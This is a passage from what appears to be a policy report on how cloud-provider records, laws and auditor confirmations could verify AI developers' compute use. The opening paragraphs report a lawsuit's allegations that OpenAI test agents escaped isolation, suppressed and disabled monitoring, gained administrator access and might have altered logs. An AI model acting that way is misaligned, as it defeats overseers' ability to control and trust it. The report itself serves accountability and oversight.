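Provider records would have been most useful for testing whether the agents were isolated. The complaint says that OpenAI assured the public its testing was strictly controlled, and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. If a provider had network records for the test machines, they could show whether those machines were exchanging data with outside addresses during those weeks, and from what date. A claim of isolation is one of the few claims about a developer's conduct that a provider could contradict directly, because a sealed environment should produce no outside traffic.

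Such records might not exist if OpenAI never switched on its flow logs. The provider's own bill for outgoing data may cover so many machines that a small amount of unexpected traffic would not stand out. If OpenAI allowed some outside connections for legitimate reasons, investigators would also have to separate those from the rest.

The provider's management log might also have helped establish how many machines the tests used and when they ran, but only if OpenAI started new virtual machines for the agents instead of running them on a cluster it already had.

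The strongest reason to ask a provider is that OpenAI's own logs may have been vulnerable to tampering. Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Auditors usually worry about staff altering a company's records, but here the company's software might have altered them without the staff knowing. The provider's power-meter and network-switch readings would be much harder for OpenAI's staff or agents to alter.

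A provider still could not have answered most of California's questions. Its records would not show what the agents were told to do, who at OpenAI saw a warning, or which of the 80 incidents were serious. Those answers would have to come from OpenAI's documents and staff.

#### The legal obstacle and the deadline

California could not have obtained the machine-assignment logs with a subpoena alone. Because it is a government body in a civil case, the Stored Communications Act would limit it to basic subscriber data unless OpenAI consented. Now that it has sued, it could ask the judge to order OpenAI to consent. A private company with a valid claim against OpenAI, which Hugging Face may have, could get the same non-content records with an ordinary subpoena.

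The state could, however, have asked the providers to preserve their records. Amazon and Microsoft keep logs of management commands for 90 days by default, so a request on 30 September, the day of California's subpoena, would have saved entries going back to 2 July. By the day of the lawsuit, the default logs at both companies went back only to 18 August, and the July entries were gone unless somebody had saved them. Investigators could have sent the same short letter to all of OpenAI's known suppliers without knowing which one hosted the agents.

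### The Justice Department's memo

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on evaluating the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI (which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence"). A good compliance programme can help a company when prosecutors decide whether to charge it, so the guidance gives developers a reason to keep better records, although it does not require them to.

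Robinson (2026) reports that a US Department of Justice (DOJ) memo advises prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did (*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The records should also cover the instructions, decisions and warnings of the people involved. The memo suggests that prosecutors ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

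Prosecutors should also ask whether a company had good reason to choose "zero data retention", under which a model's supplier does not store prompts or replies. A business might choose it to protect its customers' privacy, but it also removes the best evidence of what an agent did, and a cloud provider's records could then establish only that the machines were in use.

For a frontier developer, the question about outside companies would include its cloud providers. A developer that had saved its providers' logs, or had arranged for the providers to keep them, could answer it better than one that had let the logs expire. It could also support its account with records that neither its employees nor its agents could have changed.

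The memo says that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of keeping records (quoted in Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It also gives prosecutors no new power to demand records from providers, so they would still use grand-jury subpoenas, court orders and warrants.

Robinson adds that, under the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors would need evidence that responsible people took part with the state of mind that the offence requires, such as knowledge or, for some offences, deliberate blindness. In a case like the July break-in, they would look for that evidence mainly in OpenAI's messages and alerts. A provider's records could help date the first unusual activity, and prosecutors could ask what OpenAI's staff knew at that point.

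## Reporting duties that cloud providers already have

Officials need a separate subpoena for each case, and many of the logs may have been deleted by the time they send it. A standing duty on providers to keep or report certain records would avoid both problems. Cloud providers in the United States and the European Union already have several such duties, and governments have proposed more. But the American rules mostly concern foreign customers, and the European powers over AI models apply to developers, not to their cloud providers. None of these rules requires Microsoft to tell a regulator how many accelerator-hours OpenAI used in an American data centre last quarter, or what it used them for.

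### Identifying foreign customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to launch attacks, then abandoning the servers before investigators could identify them. According to the Commerce Department (2024), the order required the department to propose rules that would make American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (companies that rent out computing power, storage and networks) verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts.

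The proposal took three years. The Commerce Department first asked for comments in September 2021 and used them to draft the text it published in January 2024, according to BIS (2024), its bureau for export controls. By then, President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, had added a second duty. Providers would have to report to Commerce "when a foreign person transacts" with them to train certain large AI models, as Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) quotes the requirement. This duty concerned models that could help with cyberattacks.

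The 2024 proposal combined the two duties. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Commerce Proposes Rules Imposing Requirements on US IaaS Providers and Foreign Resellers*, providers would have to run a customer-identification programme and review it every year, report certain AI training, and keep records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used its account. They would also have to close the account of any foreign reseller that failed to identify its own customers.

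Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives Commerce's example of a reportable case, a foreign corporation signing an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. The provider would have had to report the agreement only if it met technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish later and update as the technology changed. The report would have included the training run's estimated number of operations and its expected start and end dates.

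An auditor testing Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining would need almost exactly those facts. But Anthropic is an American company, and providers would only have had to establish that such customers were American, not report on them. The proposal was therefore much narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme, which covered large customers of any nationality.

The definition of a foreign person depended on where a company was incorporated. A training run under a contract with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary might therefore have been reportable when the same run under a contract with its American parent was not, so a developer could avoid the report by having the parent sign the contract.

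Commerce has apparently never issued a final version of the rule. Even if it did, the training reports would omit inference, which makes up most internal use, even for foreign developers.

### The proposal that covered American developers

Order 14110 also required domestic companies to report to the government. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. In January 2024 the White House said it had begun compelling developers to report under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry.

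In September 2024 BIS proposed to make this reporting quarterly. Developers would have reported training runs above 10²⁶ operations, both those under way and those planned for the next six months. Cluster owners would have reported any cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

Because the second duty fell on whoever possessed the cluster, it would have applied to compute providers too. Microsoft or Oracle would have had to report a cluster of that size in Texas even if every tenant was American. An auditor who could see those reports would have had an official list of the largest clusters in the country, which would have helped with the problem of completeness. But the list would have left out smaller clusters, and a developer could have rented several of those.

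The reports would have been much less useful for measuring internal use. A report that a cluster existed would not have shown who rented it, for how many hours or for what. A training run or a new cluster would have triggered a report, but more inference on existing machines would not have, so a developer could have doubled its engineers' use of a finished model without having to report it.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. Three days later he told agencies to review their actions under the order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy. The revocation removed the order as a basis for both the duty to report foreign training runs and the proposal on domestic developers and clusters.

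Trump's own Order 13984 remained in force, so Commerce could still complete the customer-identification rules. A president could also revive the quarterly reports under the Defense Production Act, which does not depend on any executive order, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its reporting duties fall on developers, who must provide summaries of risk rather than computing records.

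### The rule on remote access to chips

Export controls were slow to reach cloud computing. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and said so again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally have imported them.

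The government had already been moving away from that position. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025 and never enforced, treated it as a warning sign if a cloud provider helped to train certain advanced models for companies based outside a list of favoured countries. In a January 2026 rule on selling some Nvidia and AMD chips to China, BIS required export licence applicants to name remote users who were based in China, Russia or six other places, or had parent companies there. The recipient of the chips also had to screen its customers. By February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) was describing data centres as on the "front lines of national security laws" and generally expected to investigate risks among their customers.

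BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a sender cannot protect itself by not asking about the centre's customers.

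Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A provider would thus reach the threshold by renting about 760 H100s to Chinese companies. The threshold does not apply to OpenAI, because its headquarters are in San Francisco, although it had access to about 2,300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

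#### What providers have to find out

The rule requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. One check at the start of a contract is not enough, because a data centre that begins supplying Chinese companies later also needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

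The threshold also requires operators to account for the compute they supply. Morrison Foerster explain that an operator must add up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one. An operator with Chinese customers at three linked sites could stay below the limit at each site but exceed it in total. Operators therefore need to record each customer's ultimate parent and how much capacity they supply to the restricted group. Export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years and show them to BIS on request. By default, Amazon and Microsoft keep management logs for only 90 days.

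An auditor of a US developer would want the same calculation for that developer across all its providers. The export rule would only require the calculation to cover one operator's linked sites at a time, so it would not produce a national total even for Chinese customers.

Under one exception in the rule, no licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products a shop displays or which posts a social network shows. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese social-media company may therefore need to know whether the company uses them to rank videos or to train a language model. Telemetry would be of limited use because recommender systems need training too. Purpose is the fact about a job that providers are least able to measure, so the provider would probably have to rely on the customer's description, contract terms and perhaps an inspection.

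#### American companies under the rule

The rule does not require reports on an American developer's use of American data centres. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from evading controls through data centres "in third countries". The text refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exporting chips, re-exporting them, or transferring them within a foreign country. It therefore does not apply if Nvidia delivers chips from an American warehouse to Microsoft in Iowa and OpenAI rents them there.

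One part of the rule does involve American companies. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if whoever ships the chips meets certain reporting requirements. If Microsoft expanded a data centre in Malaysia under this exemption, BIS would receive a report about the chips.

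Such a report could help an auditor find a foreign cluster missing from a developer's account. But it would probably list the cloud company, not the developer that later rented the machines, and a shipment record doesn't show how the machines were used. US export law also generally keeps this kind of information confidential.

### Bills and state laws

The best-known recent bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act, also focuses on foreigners. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would strengthen export controls on renting chips over the internet to foreign persons, but it would not cover American customers. The large majority suggests that Congress is willing to regulate cloud providers when the customer is Chinese.

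California came closer to a duty that covered domestic customers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, with a section on operators of large computing clusters. Whenever a customer rented enough computing to train one of the models the bill covered, the operator would have had to do the following:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train such a model
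- keep the network addresses it used and the times of each access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly

The section applied regardless of the customer's nationality, so Amazon would have had to keep such a file on Anthropic. But the file would have had serious gaps as evidence of internal use. The customer would have supplied the business purpose, and the operator's assessment concerned training. A developer that planned to run ten thousand coding agents on a cluster could have accurately described its purpose as "inference".

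California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped SB 1047's section on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers, so neither state's law requires cloud providers to report on the developers that rent their machines.

A regulator could not easily fill this gap alone, because the Stored Communications Act limits what cloud providers may tell a government body about a customer. A federal agency's regulation cannot override the Act, and the Act normally overrides state laws that conflict with it. Requiring Microsoft to report OpenAI's accelerator-hours to the Commerce Department every quarter would therefore probably need an act of Congress or OpenAI's consent.

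BIS's 2024 proposal largely avoided this difficulty because it would not have made providers report on their customers. Cluster owners would have reported on their own machines, and developers on their own models. A new federal rule with the same design could still obtain a list of clusters, but tenants' names would be harder to include.

### European powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers to demand information, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Act uses "provider" to mean a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. OpenAI is therefore a provider, but Microsoft does not become one merely by renting machines to OpenAI.

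Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The documentation must cover the computing used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

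Neither article lets the Commission demand information from a compute provider about its customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models, so the Commission can question them about those. It could ask Google how much computing Google used to train Gemini, but Article 91 gives it no power to ask how much Anthropic rented from Google.

The Commission could still obtain a provider's figures indirectly, by requiring the developer to hand over its copies of the provider's invoices. Those copies would be harder to distort than a summary written by the developer, because the provider has its own records and the developer would risk a large fine if the two were found to differ.

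The EU AI Act might not cover a model for months while only Anthropic's researchers use it. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and it generally exempts research and development before that point. Its introductory text says the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If Anthropic sells the same model in Europe, the Commission can ask about the model, but it would have to explain why it needs to know the hours of internal coding to assess compliance.

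### European duties on cloud providers

Three other EU laws do apply to cloud or data-centre companies directly. None of them has AI development as its subject.

The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one EU country order a service provider's representative in another to produce electronic records, without going through that country's authorities in the usual way. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can order subscriber data, which includes billing and payment details, for any crime. Orders for content and most traffic data need a judge's approval, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems.

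A French prosecutor investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, could in principle use such an order. But the Regulation covers only criminal proceedings, so the Commission could not use it to check a developer's figures under the AI Act. It also covers only data that already exists. For data that a business customer stores in the cloud, investigators should normally ask the customer first and turn to the cloud company only if they cannot identify the customer or if asking would harm the investigation. The Regulation covers hosting services in which storing data is a "defining component". Amazon's ordinary cloud should qualify, but a company that rents out bare accelerators might dispute that it does.

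The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) provides for much closer supervision. European banks and insurers depend on a few technology companies, and a long failure at one of them could disrupt the whole financial system. Since January 2025, DORA has let the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

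Supervisors can demand documents from these companies, examine their records, question staff and inspect their premises, including sites outside the EU in some circumstances. A company that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. No AI regulator has comparable powers over these companies.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is meant to protect financial firms. A supervisor could ask Microsoft whether a shortage of accelerators might interrupt services to banks, and Microsoft might mention how much capacity AI developers had reserved. But the supervisor would have no good reason to ask what OpenAI did with the capacity it had reserved. DORA is relevant here mainly because it shows public officials routinely inspecting hyperscalers before anything has gone wrong. A similar law for frontier AI would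 need to state a different purpose, and its supervisors would need to be able to interpret telemetry.

The EU's energy rules are less powerful but cover every customer. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each year to a European database, giving figures that include energy consumption, computing capacity and the volume of data entering and leaving the site. If a developer rented an entire site, the report would be an annual record of that developer's power use and data traffic. The EU publishes only aggregated results, and yearly totals could not show when a training run began. But an official with access to the individual reports could check whether a declared site was far larger or busier than the developer had said.

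### Records in another country

Providers can store records far from the machines they describe, so an investigator may have to deal with two countries' laws. For example, if Microsoft ran some of OpenAI's machines in Sweden and kept the assignment logs there, American prosecutors with a court order for those logs might have to deal with both American and Swedish law.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce records it possesses or controls, whether they are stored inside or outside the United States. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Act did not create a new type of demand, and the limits of the Stored Communications Act still apply. The FTC therefore cannot use it to obtain a log stored in Sweden if it could not obtain the same log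 stored in Virginia.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, can impose a conflicting duty. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. Machine logs are mostly non-personal, and a developer could argue that disclosing them would violate European trade secret protections.

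If an international agreement such as a mutual legal assistance treaty supports the foreign order, the provider can comply. Without one, and where there is a conflict, Article 32 sets three conditions:

1. The foreign legal system must require the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking the request to particular suspects or offences.
2. A court in that country must be able to review the provider's objections.
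3. That court must have the power to take account of the interests that EU law protects.

A US court order for one developer's logs in one criminal investigation would probably meet these conditions, but a demand that Microsoft produce every customer's accelerator-hours probably would not, because it isn't specific. The provider must also disclose only the minimum the request allows, and must tell the customer beforehand unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

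Providers face this conflict less often over invoices than over machine logs. OpenAI and Microsoft are both American, and Microsoft presumably keeps the main billing records for such a contract in the United States. Investigators can avoid many disputes by requesting those records first. Telemetry from a European site is more likely to exist only in Europe, and it is also the evidence most likely to be deleted before a legal dispute is resolved.

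The US Stored Communications Act bans providers from giving non-content records to a "governmental entity", but it defines that term as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which excludes European regulators. Under the Act, Microsoft could therefore give OpenAI's machine-assignment log to the European Commission without a warrant or OpenAI's consent, but not to the FTC. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI might still forbid this, and the Commission has no power under the AI Act to require it.

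### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Customers covered | Record or report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's January 2024 proposal; apparently never completed | Foreign persons | Proof of identity; details of large training runs | Provider's own files; Commerce for training runs |
| BIS's September 2024 proposal; never took effect | No customer reports; covered US developers and cluster owners | Quarterly reports of very large training runs and clusters | BIS |
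| Remote-access rule; in force since 19 November 2026 | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries | Checks on ownership; licence applications | Provider's own files; BIS |
| The same rule's exemption for five countries; in force | US-based companies receiving chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Reports by whoever ships the chips | BIS |
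| California's SB 1047; vetoed in 2024 | Anyone renting enough computing to train a covered model | Identity, payment, stated purpose and access times | California's Attorney General, on request |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92; enforceable since August 2026 | None, because the duties fall on developers | Technical documentation, further information and access to the model | European Commission |
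| EU e-Evidence Regulation; applicable since 18 August 2026 | Customers whose data matters to a criminal case | Existing subscriber, traffic and content data | Prosecutors and courts |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act; applicable since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Whatever supervisors need to assess risks to those firms | EU financial supervisors |
| EU data-centre energy reporting; in force since 2024 | All customers of a site combined | Yearly energy use, computing capacity and data traffic | European database |

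## Access by consent and a regular confirmation scheme

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its compute figures can give an assessor its own copies of the provider's records, or authorise the provider to answer the assessor directly. Neither option requires a subpoena or a new law. A direct answer is better evidence, and financial auditors already have detailed rules for getting one.

### Exported records and direct answers

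Exporting is quicker, because a developer can download its bills and usage reports from each provider and pass them on the same day. But the developer handles the files, so it could change a number or leave out an account that the assessor doesn't know about.

The assessor could instead log in to the developer's billing pages on the provider's website. Financial auditors sometimes check a company's cash similarly, by viewing the account on the bank's site. The developer can't alter what the assessor sees on the provider's site, but it still decides which accounts to show.

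Auditors call the stronger method confirmation. The American rules for it are in *AS 2310*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. The auditor chooses the items to check and deals directly with an outside party that knows the answer, such as a bank, both to send the request and to receive the reply. The auditor must ask again if the bank replies to the company instead, and must treat an oral reply as no reply.

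The wording of the request also affects how reliable the reply is. If an auditor asks Microsoft, "Do you agree that you supplied 160 million accelerator-hours?", a busy clerk might say yes without checking. The PCAOB notes that a blank form, on which the other party fills in the figure, may give more reliable evidence, although fewer people reply because it takes more work. It considers the evidence much weaker when the other party is asked to reply only if it disagrees, because silence could mean that it agrees or that it never opened the letter.

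The rules also require auditors to take into account any reason they know of to doubt the other party's objectivity, such as a cloud provider's shares in the developer. If nobody suitable can answer, the auditor has to use other evidence, such as signed contracts. Auditors can ask about undisclosed side agreements, which for computing might include free credits or a cluster that the provider supplies under a subsidiary's name.

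The Federal Register (2023) reports that PCAOB inspectors kept finding problems with auditors' use of confirmations, and that some enforcement cases involved auditors who had failed to keep control of the process. An AI assessor who let the developer forward the confirmation form would be making the same mistake.

### What the contracts would have to allow

Commercial contracts commonly treat each side's business information as confidential, with exceptions for written consent, professional advisers bound to secrecy, and disclosures the law requires. An assessor the developer invites may not count as either side's adviser, so the developer should give written consent. That consent would also remove the main obstacle under the Stored Communications Act, so the provider could answer a government agency as well as a private auditor.

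An invoice may also contain the provider's secrets, such as its prices, so the provider may need to consent too. The request should leave out prices, since the auditor mainly needs hours.

A short clause could be enough, such as "The customer authorises the provider to tell the auditor, without the customer's prior review, how many accelerator-hours it supplied to the customer and its affiliates in each quarter." The contract should also let the auditor ask follow-up questions and stop the developer from withdrawing its consent for a quarter that has already begun, since the developer could otherwise cancel after a month of compute use it did not want reported.

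It would help if the developer also signed a general authorisation addressed to any compute provider. The auditor could then send the form to companies the developer had not listed and ask them to reply even if the developer had used none of their compute. This would be a cheap way to start the search for undeclared computing that Baker and colleagues describe.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

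METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a company can reveal by consent and how much control it keeps. METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the work, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. Its list of the data it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute "in each domain", and benchmark scores for internal models.

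Anthropic supplied everything on that list. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

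The public can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

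Seeing the originals still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

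#### What a provider could have added

Cloud providers could have helped with the finding that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes this finding as a confident one. Providers have no records of benchmark scores, and they couldn't help with METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

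If Anthropic's providers had confirmed how many accelerator-hours they supplied in each quarter since early 2024, readers would have had an independent upper limit on its training compute. If the total had grown steadily, growth in training compute could have sped up only if Anthropic had moved machines from other work.

Even so, the total would not have settled the argument that followed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this is counted. The argument uses this model:

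rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose the providers confirmed that Anthropic's total computing had doubled, and that research labour stayed the same. The effect on progress would depend on how much of the computing went to research:

| R&D share of all computing | Growth in R&D compute | Resulting rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 40% to 30% | 1.5 times | 1.20 times |
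| Stays at 40% | 2 times | 1.37 times |
| Rises from 40% to 60% | 3 times | 1.64 times |

The confirmed total is the same in every row. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know how Anthropic divided its computing.

METR had planned to examine one such division, between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore has only the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that, from 13 to 20 July, safety took about 6% of its R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%.

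Nobody could check either percentage against a provider's total. A 6% share would be 3 million accelerator-hours if R&D used 50 million that week, and 6 million if it used 100 million, but the published figure would be 6% either way. Anthropic could make its figures much easier to check by publishing hours for every category, because those hours would have to add up to what its providers supplied.

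Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company's outside evaluators will monitor figures such as these. Anthropic could authorise its providers to answer those evaluators now. The basic weakness of access by consent is that the company could withdraw its consent later. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic instead.

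### Designing a standing scheme

A developer that agrees to a single check can schedule it for a quarter when its compute use looks acceptable. Under a standing scheme, every provider would answer the same questions each quarter. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs some such accounting of compute, because a developer could otherwise do the prohibited work on machines that nobody monitors.

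#### Who takes part and what they report

The scheme could cover any developer that, together with its affiliates, has computing capacity equivalent to 100,000 H100s from all sources. Anthropic had more than ten times that at the end of 2025. The total should include machines the developer owns, so that it can't leave the scheme by buying its own. Capacity would be a better test for inclusion than California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, since internal use is mostly inference.

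The provider should report only what it can measure: accelerator-hours by type of chip, the largest number of chips assigned at one time, the dates of big changes, and any machines it rented from another provider. The developer would separately declare how it divided the hours. Adding up hours from different types of chip requires conversion ratios, and Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish the ones they use.

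They would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the developer had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing each used. If 10% of this computing were really used for capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project, though somebody would still have to recognise it from the developer's description.

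#### How often, to whom and for how long

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. Quarterly confirmations would be less work for the auditor, but the auditor couldn't check a 14-day wait or a six-week delay from a quarterly total. A reasonable compromise is a quarterly form with weekly figures attached, which adds only 13 numbers per chip type.

The form should go to an audit firm with no stake in the developer or the provider. The firm could publish its conclusion and send the details to a regulator if the law provided for one. Lifland would like public disclosure but considers it less essential than verification. The auditor should also test the provider's metering system periodically. It could start from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which give procedures for assessing a cloud company's AI controls.

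Signed confirmations are tiny files, so everyone can keep them for seven years or more. The provider should keep the supporting logs and telemetry until the auditor has finished reviewing the quarter, and preferably for another year, because suspicions about compute use in January may not arise until autumn.

#### Data centres that the developer owns

A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to fill in the form, so the auditor would have to rely on chip deliveries, electricity bills and its own instruments. Kimpson's experiment with a sensor on a chip's power supply gives some reason for optimism about the instruments. A detector that had learned only from idle time and permitted inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways.

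The auditor would still have to witness the reference recordings, and no such instrument can identify whose inference it is measuring. The auditor should therefore report hours from these sites as "declared and partly checked", separately from hours that an outside provider has confirmed.

#### Penalties

A voluntary scheme has to rely mainly on contracts and embarrassment. The auditor could publish a notice whenever a developer withdrew or a provider failed to reply. Dean and Larsen expect real liability to lead to a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board would want to be very sure they weren't signing something false.

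Leaving out a provider should carry the heaviest penalties, because it does more damage than a wrong number on one form. Dean and Larsen would also have companies state that they are neither using outside computing to get around the disclosure nor misclassifying capabilities work. A company later found to have done either couldn't easily blame a vague definition. A developer that finds and promptly corrects its own mistake should face little or no penalty, or it will have a reason to keep quiet.

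### A sample confirmation

Imagine a developer called Larkfield that rents from a provider called Northgate. Larkfield has already declared 121.44 million accelerator-hours at Northgate for the first quarter of 2027, 12.1 million of them for internal use. The auditor, who has not told Northgate either figure, sends it a blank form and receives this reply:

| Question | Northgate's answer |
|---|---|
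| Customer | Larkfield and all its subsidiaries |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| H100 hours | 129.60 million (January 44.64, February 40.32, March 44.64) |
| H200 hours | 14.88 million (all in March) |
| Total accelerator-hours | 144.48 million; weekly figures attached |
| Most accelerators assigned at one time | 80,000, from 1 March |
| Large changes | Handed over 20,000 H200s on 1 March |
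| Machines rented from another provider | The 20,000 H200s, from Southmoor |
| Hours lost to faults (included above) | 2.9 million |
| Other agreements to supply the customer | None |
| Detailed records kept until | 31 March 2028 |
| Purpose of the work | Not known to Northgate |
| Signature | Northgate's finance director, sent directly to the auditor |

Northgate's total is 23.04 million hours higher than Larkfield's, a difference of 16%. The auditor had decided in advance to investigate any difference above 2%. The missing hours equal about 10,700 chips running for the whole quarter, so they may come from an undeclared research cluster or a bookkeeping problem.

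The auditor asks Northgate to divide the hours by account. One account held 10,000 H100s all quarter, or 21.6 million hours. Northgate says it uses the chips to sell Larkfield's model to its own customers. Larkfield pays for them but had thought of them as Northgate's computing. Epoch AI calls it ambiguous whether such computing should count as the developer's.

The auditor checks the explanation. Northgate charges its customers by the token, so the auditor compares the number of tokens Northgate billed with the number that 10,000 H100s could plausibly produce. The two match reasonably well, so the auditor adds the 21.6 million hours to customer service.

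The other 1.44 million hours equal 20,000 chips for three days. Northgate counted the H200s from 1 March, when it handed them over, but Larkfield counted them from 4 March, when they passed its tests. Northgate's power readings show that the chips did little work during those three days, so the auditor records the hours as idle.

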